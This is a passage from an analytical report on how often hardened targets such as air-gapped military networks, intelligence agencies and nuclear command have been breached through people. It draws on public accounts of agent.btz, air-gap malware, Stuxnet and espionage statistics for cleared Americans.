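In 2008 a common computer worm got onto the US military's classified networks, although the military kept them apart from the internet, gave access only to cleared people, and had a team at the National Security Agency (NSA) that searched for intruders. The infection is the best-documented test of premise 2 on a classified network, but officials disagreed about whether it was deliberate.

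Lynn (2010), *Defending a New Domain*, written while he was US deputy secretary of defense, is the best-known official account of a breach of classified networks. Someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Malicious code, which Lynn says a foreign intelligence agency had put on the drive, copied itself onto a network run by US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the region. It then spread unnoticed across classified and unclassified systems. Lynn called this a "digital beachhead" from which data could pass to foreign servers, and the most significant breach of US military computers ever. In a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pentagon's New Cyberstrategy*, he admitted that until then the Pentagon "did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

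*Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) describes how the worm agent.btz was discovered on classified US networks, based on interviews with two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. The worm had circulated on the internet for months and had turned up on a NATO government's military computers in June 2008. That October, an NSA analyst noticed signals from inside the classified system as the worm tried to contact an outside computer for instructions. Investigators found it on SIPRNet, which carries secret material for the Defense and State departments, and on JWICS, which carries top-secret intelligence. At first they couldn't tell how long it had been there.

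Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never identified the one that started the outbreak. Afghanistan had the most infections. One former official was fairly confident that somebody had used a drive at a public kiosk and then plugged it into a classified machine.

*Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the clean-up, Operation Buckshot Yankee, took nearly 14 months, with interruptions. The general in charge of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer after more than a month. The NSA's monitoring had caught the worm's signals, but the military lacked the basic inventory it needed to remove the worm quickly.

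### An attack or an accident

Nobody seriously disputes that the infection happened, but Lynn's claim that a foreign agency was behind it is disputed. General Keith Alexander, who led the NSA, called the infection "a serious intrusion into our classified networks" in a speech reported by The Washington Times (2010).

Some of the people who fought the worm were reluctant to call it the work of a hostile government. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security firm Symantec had rated a very low risk. One officer told Shachtman that months of forensic work had never made its origin clear. SecurityWeek reported a similar objection from Chester Wisniewski of the security firm Sophos. Lynn told Shachtman that the worm was tied to a foreign intelligence service but wouldn't discuss the evidence. He agreed that it wasn't a very capable threat, but argued that a compromise by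 something so basic showed the need for a new strategy.

Nakashima's sources were split too. Some were certain the worm's makers had aimed it at the Defense Department, while others thought Russian criminals could have written it to collect any records worth selling. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security later attributed it to one or more Russian groups, according to Drudge Retort's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives*, a repost of an interview with a veteran named Henkel. That attribution doesn't establish whether the makers meant the worm to reach a particular network. Henkel said that American personnel in Afghanistan bought drives in local markets, and by this account hostile groups noticed and began supplying infected ones to the sellers. That would be a deliberate attack on the US military with no particular employee or network in mind, though the story rests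 on one man's memory.

If a foreign agency planted the worm, a state deliberately crossed the air gap by exploiting an everyday habit. That would support premise 2, but only as one success out of an unknown number of attempts. If the worm arrived by accident, nobody deceived anyone, and agent.btz isn't a case of social engineering. It would still weaken the case for relying on isolation, since a determined attacker should be able to get at least as far as an undirected worm. Either way, whoever carried the drive was probably cleared and meant no harm, and vetting does least to prevent that kind of failure.

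The number of people who carried data across the gap explains much of what went wrong. Isolation is supposed to keep this number, *N*, small, but in 2008 moving data on portable drives was an ordinary part of military work. The Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon computer networks attacked*, written during the outbreak, describes officers who wore drives full of important files on lanyards round their necks. If 10,000 people carry data across, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of bringing in something harmful, the chance of at least one infection in a year is 63%. If only 100 people carry data, the chance is 1%. The Pentagon banned the drives in November 2008, but troops depended on them to share combat imagery and reports, and it partly lifted the ban in 2010.

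There is much less evidence that anything got out. Officials told Nakashima they had found no sign that agent.btz reached its master computer or delivered secret documents to anyone. Shachtman points out that SIPRNet and JWICS had only very limited connections to the public internet, so an attacker might not have learned that the worm had arrived. But an officer who took part in the operation told him it was unclear whether information had left. Barrett (2010), in *Details Surface on Major U.S. Military PC Breach*, wrote that a foreign agent had stolen critical data on two wars, whereas Lynn had written only that data could leave.

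The intrusion that Lynn called the most significant breach of US military computers involved no proven loss of data, so by Verizon's definition it would be only an "incident" and wouldn't appear in the company breach figures. The army analyst Chelsea Manning, an authorised user, caused a far larger known loss from classified networks by passing files to WikiLeaks.

### Protected and unprotected networks of the same institutions

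Comparing two networks at one institution avoids some of the differences between a company and a hardened target, because many of the same employees use both networks and the same foreign intelligence services want to get into them.

In the campaign that US investigators code-named Titan Rain, attackers using websites in China breached hundreds of unclassified networks at the Defense Department and other agencies. Officials said that classified systems had not been compromised (Washington Post, quoted in Schneier's *U.S. Government Computers Attacked from China*). In 2014, an official confirmed to the press that hackers had got into the unclassified network of the White House's executive office (Los Angeles Times, *White House computer network is hacked, official says*, 2014). Anonymous sources said the hackers hadn't reached a classified network (ITPro, *Hackers access White House computers*).

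Officials gave similar assurances after intrusions at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2011, the State Department in 2014, the Joint Staff's email system in 2015 and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, in 2025. The 2025 attackers exploited a software flaw, so that intrusion is not evidence of how well staff resist deception.

States still break into many connected government networks. The Hacker News' *Asian State-Backed Group TGR-STA-1030 Breaches 70 Government, Infrastructure Entities* (2026) describes an espionage group that breached at least 70 organisations in 37 countries in about a year, partly through phishing emails. The victims included five national police or border agencies and three finance ministries. The group copied data from email servers, including updates on military operations, so connected networks can hold valuable secrets too.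 Lynn had already reported that adversaries took thousands of files, including weapons blueprints and operational plans, from the networks of the United States, its allies and its contractors.

The assurances about classified systems deserve little weight. An agency has reasons to give one whether or not it is true, and often does so before the investigation is over. The official giving it may also believe it and be wrong. Judging by Lynn's remark, in the summer of 2008 the Pentagon would have confidently denied any compromise of its classified network, though agent.btz may already have been on it.

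Secrecy also exaggerates the contrast between open and classified networks. Suppose the public knows of 200 compromises on an institution's open networks and two on its classified ones, an apparent ratio of 100 to one. If defenders are half as likely to notice a classified compromise, and a tenth as likely to disclose one they notice, the true ratio is only five to one. The classified networks still do better in this invented example, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

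Some of the difference also arises because nobody can send a phishing email from the internet to an account on a properly separate network. This is a benefit of isolation, but it is not evidence that the same employees become harder to deceive when they use a classified terminal.

### Malware built to cross air gaps

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed every publicly known set of tools for attacking air-gapped networks. It counted 17 over about 15 years, including four that came to light in the first half of 2020. ESET attributed them all to the kind of well-resourced group that states usually sponsor. All 17 were designed for spying, and at least one could also carry out sabotage.

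All 17 toolkits used USB drives to cross the gap, so each attack needed a person to carry the drive. Academic researchers have demonstrated many ways to get data off an isolated computer without anyone carrying it out, but ESET found no publicly confirmed case of a real attacker using one. In most cases, the attackers first infected an internet-connected computer and relied on an unsuspecting employee to take a drive across. A rarer kind of attack involved no connected computer, and ESET concluded that an operative or collaborator on site must have carried out the attack.

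The company figures do carry over to the first stage of the more common kind of attack, which is getting into a connected computer. Where ESET could tell how attackers did this, the methods differed little from those in ordinary attacks and included emails with malicious links or attachments. The attacker then has to wait for somebody to carry a drive to the isolated network.

An attacker who wants secrets needs the drive to go in and come back out. These two steps don't fail independently, because an employee who moves files between the two networks every day will make both trips without any persuasion. About half of the toolkits could bring information out but gave the attackers no way to send new commands in, so the attackers gained access to information but hardly any control.

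The human-element share of 100% partly follows from ESET's definition, which covers only malware with an offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker. The count therefore leaves out intruders who find a network connection that defenders had overlooked or trusted. *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu*, a Centrum.cz report on an investigation that the security firm Sygnia published in June 2026, describes such a case. A Chinese espionage group reached a network with no internet access through a chain of linked servers, so nobody had to carry a drive. The earliest traces date from 2016. That network had no air gap by Shirey's strict definition, because a physical connection existed. SIPRNet, as Shachtman describes it, didn't have one either.

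The figure of 17 doesn't give a breach rate, because it is a count of toolkit designs, and one toolkit may have reached dozens of networks or none. The count is also incomplete, because ESET discovers new malware largely from data that its customers' computers send back, and isolated computers send nothing. Several toolkits were active for years before anyone exposed them.

ESET learned of three of the 17 in its survey from the "Vault 7" leak of CIA documents, which describe them as in operation between 2013 and 2016. It had never found a sample of any of the three in use. This suggests that the public record is missing a good deal, though three is a tiny sample and the CIA may hide its tools better than most.

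Discoveries since 2021 follow the same pattern. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes one group's attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019 and on a government body in an EU country between 2022 and 2024. The embassy attack depended on deceiving a user into opening a malicious file disguised as a folder. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, describes a North Korean group that used removable media to pass commands and data between isolated systems.

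### Infected drives in Japan's army

A case that became public in June 2026 closely resembles the agent.btz case. Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force received eight USB drives during earthquake relief in March 2024, and six of them carried malware previously linked to Chinese hackers. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) gives this account, citing an investigation by the newspaper Nikkei. Staff at a regional headquarters used the drives until February 2025, when a soldier noticed that a computer was running slowly. By then, staff had plugged the drives into more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements.

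The army's rules required scans when a drive arrived and again during use. But the army had excluded USB drives from its antivirus checks and couldn't explain why, according to 聯合新聞網's *隨身碟藏中國病毒 自衛隊系統遭侵入1年未察覺*, a Taiwanese account of the same investigation. The drives had also bypassed normal procurement because they came in with the relief effort, Cluley (2026) explains in *USB drives carrying China-linked malware infected Japanese military networks*. The emergency opened a way around the rules, and no attacker had to cause that emergency. Jiji Press' *Malware-Infected USB Brought in by GSDF Member* reports that in September the army said a service member had brought in an infected stick, but it couldn't determine where the stick had come from.

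It is again unclear whether anyone was targeting the army. The drives were cheap counterfeits of a kind sold to the public, and the army's investigators thought the malware had probably got onto them during assembly.

The army said that no secrets had leaked because the malware couldn't reach the internet from the closed network, according to *Китайські флешки зламали військові системи японської армії*, a Ukrainian report by 24 Канал. That argument is weaker than it sounds because staff routinely used drives to move data between the closed and open systems, and the toolkits in ESET's survey got data out on drives carried back from closed networks. Nobody has reported that this happened in Japan. But the army took nearly a year to notice the infection, and the full story came out another 16 months later through leaked documents.

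### Stuxnet and the reported insider

Stuxnet, which security researchers found in 2010, is the clearest public case of malware that crossed an air gap and then broke machinery. It damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at the Natanz plant. Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms*, citing Symantec's analysis, recounts that Stuxnet travelled on USB drives, that most of the infected computers were in Iran, and that its makers had built it to attack one particular industrial control system.

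Stuxnet gave its attackers limited control over equipment in an isolated plant. They couldn't direct the worm remotely once it was inside, so they had to build their instructions into it beforehand, which took detailed knowledge of the equipment. They also wanted only to break the machines, which is easier than operating a complex system for their own purposes. Stuxnet shows that isolation can fail with physical consequences, but not how often this happens, since nobody outside the governments involved knows how many similar operations failed.

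How the worm got into the plant is still in dispute. Press reports in 2019 said that an Iranian engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence helped bring it in. A Dutch newspaper reported in 2024 that the recruit was a Dutch engineer, but some specialists doubted its account of how he did it. No government has confirmed either version. If either is right, the attack depended on recruiting a particular person with access to the plant, which is closer to classic espionage than to the breaches counted in the company figures. If a contractor carried the worm in unknowingly, Stuxnet looks more like agent.btz. Symantec found that Stuxnet could run from an infected drive without anyone launching it, so the carrier need not have been tricked.

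Some defenders expect isolation to push attackers towards recruiting insiders. India's air chief, Ashutosh Dixit, told a security conference that an insider threat has arisen because outsiders cannot mount a cyber attack on his air-gapped networks. His point about insiders is reasonable, but outsiders have got into air-gapped networks through infected drives.

### Safeguards on the US secret network

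The DoD Office of Inspector General found in its *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) that officials at six Army, Navy and Air Force bases hadn't corrected failings from earlier audits. Approving officials didn't keep completed and approved SIPRNet access forms for every user, and nobody had a process to check that users took their annual security training.

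The missing access forms probably matter more than the missing training, since training achieved little in the San Diego trial. An access form records that someone confirmed a user's clearance and need to know. Without it, an organisation can't easily show that everyone with access to a compartment should have it.

None of this amounts to a compromise, and the full report is classified, so the public can't see how many users were affected or what else the auditors found. Six bases are also a small part of a worldwide network. Still, the audit makes it unsafe to estimate a hardened target's breach rate from its written rules, particularly as the services had already been warned once.

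In the table below, "confidence" refers to the public account of each case.

| Case | Network | Role of a person | Information or control access | Confidence in the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Rain, 2000s | Hundreds of unclassified US government networks | Not public | Entry to the networks; full losses not public | High on the breaches, low on the denial about classified systems |
| agent.btz, 2008 | US secret and top-secret military networks | Carried an infected drive across, probably unknowingly | Malware got in; no evidence that information got out | High on the infection, low on intent |
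| Stuxnet, found 2010 | Isolated Iranian enrichment plant | Carried the worm in; recruitment disputed | Control, limited to sabotage | High on the damage, low on the insider |
| White House, 2014 | Unclassified | Not public | Entry and disruption | High on the breach, low on the denial about classified systems |
| ESET's 17 toolkits, to 2020 | Various air-gapped networks | Carried a USB drive in every case, usually unknowingly | Mostly information | High on the designs, low on the number of victims |
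| GoldenJackal, 2019–2024 | Air-gapped systems at an embassy and an EU government body | Carried a drive and, at the embassy, opened a disguised file | Information | Medium; one company's analysis |
| Sygnia's case, from 2016 | Network without internet access | None needed to cross into it | Information, and the ability to run commands on servers | Medium; one company's investigation |
| Japan's army, 2024–2025 | Closed network for classified data | Brought in and used infected drives | Malware got in; the army denies any leak | High on the infection, low to medium on the denial |

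## Intelligence agencies: how often cleared people betray them

Most of the people who carried infected drives onto classified networks probably meant no harm. Intelligence agencies also lose secrets through cleared people who betray them deliberately, and the public record is good enough to estimate how often this happens. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for a US defence research centre, analysed 209 Americans who committed espionage or a closely related offence.

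Herbig worked mainly from open sources such as press reports, biographies and published case histories. The 209 people she counted include those convicted in court, but also some who defected, died before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. She also counted people who tried to spy and failed. Her criteria would exclude anyone tricked into unknowingly helping a foreign service.

She groups them by the year in which they began.

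| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Held a clearance when they began | 51 | 50 | 37 |
| Volunteers, where known | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruits, where known | 49% | 36% | 41% |
| Passed information | 91% | 61% | 72% |
| Lasted five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

The 1980s had five cleared offenders a year, compared with about 1.5 in the other two periods. Herbig attributes the decade's many failures to young enlisted servicemen who offered secrets for money and usually got caught. Prosecution policy also changed. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier study from the same series, attributes part of a threefold rise in public cases to a greater willingness to prosecute and to new laws that made prosecution easier. These changes made disclosure more likely, so the number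 of known spies would have risen even if the number of spies had not.

The group that began spying in 1990 or later is the most relevant today, but 29 of its 67 members held no clearance, including a taekwondo instructor and a pizza parlour clerk. Some of the 29 worked with an accomplice who had access, some sold what they remembered from an old job, and others passed on information that was never classified. The betrayal rate among cleared people has to be based on the 37 who held clearances.

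### How rare a known betrayal is

With about four million clearance holders over the 26 years from 1990 to 2015, the calculation is:

**(4,000,000 × 26) / 37 ≈ 2.8 million**

That is one known cleared offender per 2.8 million holders a year, or about 1.4 a year across the whole US government.

The four million is approximate, because nobody produced a comprehensive count before 2010. *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), reports that congressional auditors estimated 3.2 million for 1993 and 2.4 million in 2009, though the 2009 estimate left out some intelligence staff. The official figure for 2012 was 4.9 million. The total peaked at 5.1 million in 2013 and fell to about 4.2 million in 2015, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. The rate for the whole period would be one offender per 1.7 million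 holders a year using the lowest of these figures, or one per 3.6 million using the highest.

Many of those people have no access to secrets. The *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists about 4.03 million people as eligible for access on 1 October 2017, of whom only 2.83 million had been briefed and given it. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) puts the two figures at 4.24 million and 2.95 million. The eligible population has kept growing in recent years, according to ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers. If only the 2.83 million people with access in 2017 are counted, the rate would be one known offender per two million people a year.

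The rate also differs greatly between clearance levels. Of the 37 cleared offenders, 26 held Top Secret clearances and 11 held Secret ones. In 2017, about 1.3 million people were eligible at the Top Secret level and 2.7 million at lower levels. On those figures, there was one offender a year for every 1.3 million people at the Top Secret level and one for every 6.4 million at lower levels, so the Top Secret rate was about five times as high. This may be because foreign services try harder to reach people with Top Secret access, because those people have more to offer, or because the government watches them more closely and so catches more of them.

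In the later group as a whole, 28% were caught before they passed any information. If the same was true of the 37 cleared offenders, about 27 passed information, or one per 3.9 million clearance holders a year.

These rates can't be compared with the click rates in the San Diego phishing trial, where most people who clicked didn't know they were doing anything wrong. Herbig's data doesn't include intelligence analysts who click on a bad link or carry an infected drive across an air gap. The low rate is evidence about how often cleared people knowingly betray their employer, but it provides little evidence about how easily they can be fooled.

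### Spies who are missing from the count

Herbig and Wiskoff describe their cases as a subset of a larger number. Some cases are still classified. In others, the government identified a spy but chose not to prosecute, often because a trial would have exposed secrets. Some spies have never been found.

The dates in Herbig's list allow a rough estimate of how many spies a count misses because they have not yet been caught. By the end of 1989, 142 of the people on the list had begun spying. About 30 of them were not arrested until 1990 or later, including Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). A count made in January 1990 would therefore have missed at least a fifth of the spies who had already started. If the count for the later group is incomplete to the same degree, the number of cleared offenders in it should be about 47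 rather than 37, and the rate one per 2.2 million.

That correction is a minimum, because it uses only spies whom the authorities eventually caught. Some took many years to catch. Larry Wu-tai Chin, who worked for the CIA, began spying for China in 1952 and was arrested in 1985. Marta Velazquez, who held posts in several US government departments, became a Cuban agent in 1983, but her indictment was not public until 2013.

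The same problem affects the apparent decline in long espionage careers, from 37% to 18%. Herbig calls the decline heartening, and better detection may well explain part of it. But someone who began spying in 2012 could not have reached five years by 2015, and the figures omit anyone who began in the 1990s and has never been caught.

The next table shows how the rate changes with the share of cleared offenders who become publicly known. The last two columns apply each rate to an agency of 20,000 cleared people over 26 years.

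| Share publicly known | One offender a year per | Expected at the agency | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8 million holders | 0.19 | 17% |
| 50% | 1.4 million | 0.37 | 31% |
| 10% | 280,000 | 1.9 | 84% |
| 1% | 28,000 | 19 | over 99.9% |

Nobody outside government knows which row is right, and the government may not know either. Even in the bottom row, 99.9% of cleared people would go 25 years without betraying anyone, but the agency would still have had about 19 spies.

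Screening probably won't find most spies. Herbig and Wiskoff counted at least six Americans who were vetted again while spying and kept their clearances. They also found that 80% of known spies had shown at least one of the warning signs in the official vetting guidelines, but many innocent people show them too. If 10% (an invented figure) of four million clearance holders had such a sign, investigators would have 400,000 people to look into, and roughly one of them would begin spying in a given year and later become known.

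### From one person to one agency

At the known rate, an agency of 20,000 would have on average about 0.2 cleared offenders in 26 years, so most agencies of that size would have none. The CIA is a natural comparison because, although its staff numbers are secret, outside estimates have been around 20,000.

At least one serving CIA officer began spying in the period. According to Herbig, Harold James Nicholson, a former station chief who trained new officers, started selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He gave the Russians the names and assignments of all the trainees he had worked with. He failed a routine polygraph test in October 1995, and the FBI arrested him in November 1996. Ames belongs to the earlier group because he began in 1985, though he remained free until February 1994. Herbig's list for the later period also includes two former CIA officers, Douglas Groat and John Kiriakou,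 neither of whom held a clearance when he began. Kiriakou leaked to recipients in the United States.

So the CIA had at least one known case, compared with 0.2 expected at the average rate. A single case could be bad luck, since an agency with 0.2 expected cases has a 17% chance of having one or more. Nearly everyone at the CIA also needs a high-level clearance, and at the Top Secret rate the expected number is about 0.4, with a 33% chance of at least one case. Using the CIA as an example also introduces a selection effect, because it comes to mind partly for its famous spies.

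Still, there are good reasons to expect a higher rate there. A foreign service gains far more from recruiting a CIA officer than a clerk who might one day need to see a Secret document, so it will direct more of its effort at the CIA. Suppose an agency employs 0.5% of all clearance holders but receives 5% of all recruitment attempts. If each attempt is as likely to succeed there as elsewhere, the agency will have ten times the average rate of recruits. CIA officers also meet foreign officials as part of their work, so one who decides to volunteer as a spy can more easily find a buyer. However, regular polygraph tests may expose spies who would go unnoticed elsewhere, which would raise the number of known spies without any increase in the actual number.

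The agency's record since 2015 supports the same conclusion. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, began dealing with Chinese intelligence in 2010, but the FBI did not arrest him until 2018, after Herbig's study had appeared. In October 2024, Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst since 2016, printed two Top Secret documents about an ally's planned military action, photographed them and sent them to people who were not authorized to see them. The documents were on social media the next day. TRT World's *Ex-CIA analyst who leaked Israel's plan to strike Iran gets three years in prison* reports, citing the US Justice Department, that he pleaded guilty in January 2025 and was later sentenced to 37 months.

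An average over four million people is therefore a poor guide to the rate at a heavily targeted agency. It is probably an even worse guide to a particular team within that agency, where the expected number of cases is tiny and the risk depends almost entirely on whether someone is trying to recruit its members.

### Deceived, recruited and volunteer insiders

Premise 2 is about outsiders manipulating people, so it matters how many of these insiders began helping because of an outsider. A deceived insider doesn't know whom they are helping, or that they are helping anyone. A recruit agrees to help after someone else approaches them, while a volunteer makes the first approach.

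Of the 67 people in the later group, 39 volunteered, 27 were recruited and Herbig could not classify one. A foreign intelligence service recruited 16 of the 27, a friend eight and a relative three. These figures include people without clearances, and Herbig's lists of names suggest that volunteering was more common among cleared people. Excluding those she lists as uncleared leaves 38 people, 37 with clearances and one whose status is unknown. Of these 38, 27 volunteered, ten were recruited and one is unclassified, so about three-quarters of the cleared offenders volunteered.

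Ten cleared recruits in 26 years is about one per 10 million clearance holders a year. That is the closest figure in the public record to a rate at which other people persuade cleared Americans to betray secrets. The rate is very low, but the success rate per attempt is unknown, because nobody has published the number of approaches and a refusal doesn't appear in the data unless it becomes public. If foreign services, friends and relatives made 100 approaches to cleared people in those years, one in ten worked, but if they made 10,000, only one in a thousand did. Herbig and Wiskoff report that all but one of the Americans recruited by a foreign service went on to pass information, but that figure leaves out the people who turned a recruiter down.

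The cases show how much the labels leave out.

Cuba recruited Ana Montes before she had any secrets to give. In 1984, as a part-time graduate student in Washington, she became friends with Velazquez, who was already working for Cuba and recruited her. According to Herbig, Cuban intelligence trained both women in 1985, including in how to pass a polygraph test. Montes became the DIA's top specialist on Cuba and reported to Havana for 17 years, until her arrest in September 2001. Cuba also recruited Kendall Myers, who passed it State Department secrets, before he got his clearance. Very few people apply for access intending to spy, but these cases show that a patient recruiter can get a spy into a hardened target without persuading anyone already inside, by approaching a student years before any security officer vets them.

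Benjamin Bishop is listed in the data as a volunteer, which is hard to reconcile with the account of his case. He was a 59-year-old contractor at US Pacific Command with a Top Secret clearance when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference in 2011. They became lovers, and she asked for help with her research. He gave her classified information on subjects including nuclear war plans, early-warning radar and missile defence. The press called it a honey trap. Prosecutors never charged or named the woman, so the public doesn't know whether she was working for Chinese intelligence, which would make Bishop a victim of social engineering in the ordinary sense, or whether nobody recruited him.

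The rules required Bishop to report the relationship. He listed her on his disclosure forms, but under a masculine version of her name. A duty to report approaches works much less well when the person doesn't want the approach to stop. Colleagues can't be relied on to report it either. Herbig cites a 1994 opinion poll in which people split evenly between those who would immediately report a co-worker for breaking security rules and those who would first urge the co-worker to stop. Actual reporting among cleared staff was extremely low.

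John Walker, the Navy radioman whose arrest led to the founding of Herbig's research centre, volunteered to spy. Her list dates his spying for the Soviet Union from 1968, and the FBI caught him 17 years later. He worked with cryptographic material, which can let an enemy read messages the spy has never seen, so limiting what Walker himself could read did little to limit the damage. He also brought in his brother, his son and a friend, all listed as recruits, which gave the Soviets three more sources whom no foreign officer had to persuade. While in prison, Nicholson similarly drew his son into selling the Russians what Nicholson still remembered.

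This clustering is another way the approvers under a multi-person rule can fail together. Friends and relatives account for 11 of the 27 recruits in the later group. Several members of the ring around Clyde Conrad in the US Army passed secrets to the same two Soviet-bloc countries.

### People who acted without a recruiter

For some of the largest losses, there is no public evidence that a foreign service's recruiter approached the person responsible. Chelsea Manning's disclosures began in 2009. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a huge number of documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Herbig treats leaks as a type of espionage, and in seven cases from 1990 onwards the secrets went to recipients in the United States, usually journalists or other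 public outlets. Snowden isn't among her 209, although she discusses him.

These people show how much information one authorised user can take, but they are weak evidence that an outsider could have made them do it. An outsider might have encouraged them, given them a grievance or offered an audience, but they decided for themselves whether and when to act. An attacker with a particular target can't count on someone like Manning working there.

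Motives are equally mixed among the people who went to foreign governments. Money was a motive for 28% of the later group and divided loyalties for 22%, and 68% received no payment. Many recruits also had a tie that a recruiter could use. In the earlier data, Herbig and Wiskoff found that foreign services recruited two-fifths of the spies who had relatives or other close connections abroad, but only 6% of the rest. A stranger with no such tie may succeed less often than the overall figures suggest, though Bishop's case began with a stranger.

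The newest DIA case involves another volunteer, Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the agency's Insider Threat Division and held a Top Secret clearance. The FBI learned in March 2025 that Laatsch had offered secrets to a friendly foreign government (Gokmen, 2026, *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*). He then left classified documents in a Virginia park for an undercover agent who he believed represented that government. The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025, and his guilty plea became public in August 2026. Prosecutors described him as unhappy with the Trump administration (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info with foreign government*).

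Foreign intelligence services still recruit people. In August 2025 a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor whom a Chinese intelligence officer had first approached on social media. A few recent prosecutions can't show whether the ratio of volunteers to recruits has changed, because they include only people the FBI caught.

### What an outside persuader could add

An outside persuader could deceive or recruit insiders, but would have to find existing volunteers. There is no public rate for deceived insiders at intelligence agencies, because a duped employee has usually committed no crime and no database like Herbig's tracks such cases. This is a serious gap in the evidence against premise 2, since most of the company cases relied on deception.

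In FBI stings, it can be hard to tell whether the agency found a volunteer or created a recruit. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine specialist, had recently visited Belarus and was not following security rules. An undercover agent courted him for months, mostly online, and then the FBI sent him a letter that appeared to come from a Russian. He agreed to help within hours. Herbig counts him as a recruit, although his only recruiters worked for the US government. He said afterwards that he needed money and liked the thrill.

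Hoffman and Laatsch both knew they were betraying secrets but were wrong about who was receiving them. An outsider could therefore recruit a willing insider by posing as the buyer the insider wanted, without having to talk a loyal person into treason. But the FBI picked these two because of what they had already done. Their quick agreement therefore suggests that an attacker's success depends heavily on finding the few people who are already close to betraying secrets, not that the next submariner or analyst would say yes. The FBI has advantages in finding them that a foreign service lacks, including access to security records and court-approved surveillance.

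Almost everything in this record concerns access to information rather than control of systems. That is partly because Herbig looked for people who passed or tried to pass information, so someone who misused a control system for their own ends might never have entered her data. One of her cases came closer to control. Brian Orr, a computer engineer at a US Air Force laboratory, lost his access in 2011 but kept technical data about the network that controls military satellites. The data could have helped someone disrupt or destroy the system. He sold it for $5,000 to someone from the FBI posing as an agent of China. A real buyer would still have needed a way into the network to use the data.

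## Nuclear command: lapses, safeguards and no known unauthorised launch

There is no public record of an unauthorised nuclear launch in any country. Spies and infected drives have got into hardened targets many times, but most of these breaches threatened information rather than control. A launch would require control, so nuclear command is the hardest case for premise 2. The clean record is reassuring, but official inquiries have found that people who guard and handle these weapons skipped required checks and ignored alarms.

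### From the president to the missile

Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons. The president doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation than to refusal.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a report for FAS, sets out the steps in a US nuclear launch. The president chooses a strike plan and gives an identifying code to a military command centre, probably the one at the Pentagon. The centre turns the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, containing the plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Launch crews compare the authentication codes with sealed ones from their own safes. Nobody can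 recall a missile in flight, and land-based missiles could leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order. Submarine missiles would be ready in about 15 minutes.

The president carries a card with an identity code that guards against someone impersonating the president. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his card for months, and the FBI recovered Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the attempt on his life in 1981. But the card can't unlock a weapon, so losing it weakened only one of the safeguards.

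Further down the chain of command, sealed codes guard against a forged order, and weapon locks guard against a crew or thief who has a weapon but no order. Under the two-person rule, the two officers in each land-based crew must turn their keys at the same moment, and a submarine launch reportedly takes four people. Personnel screening is meant to keep unstable or unreliable people out of these jobs.

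*On the Precipice*, another FAS report (Hays, 2026), describes the two aims behind this design. Positive control means that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, and negative control means that they never work otherwise. The two aims can conflict. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five launch crews, and the votes of any two are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other three refused. This protects a genuine order from a few refusals, but it also means that a false order would need the cooperation of only four of the ten officers. The locks offset much of that risk, because even ten willing officers would lack the unlocking codes until an order arrived.

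Any one person who knows a secret can leak it, while an unauthorised launch needs codes and several people in the right places. Bishop, the contractor who told his lover about nuclear war plans, gave her no means of carrying them out. But launch crews have to obey a genuine order within minutes, whereas an office that guards documents can refuse a doubtful request and look into it for a week, so the designers of a launch system can't keep adding approvers.

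The system also has an emergency exception that lets a senior officer aboard an airborne command post direct nuclear operations if an attack disables the command centres on the ground. Hays notes that the procedures are classified, so outsiders can't judge how well they would resist a false emergency.

### Other nuclear states

Eight other states have nuclear weapons, and the public knows far less about how these states control them. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons.

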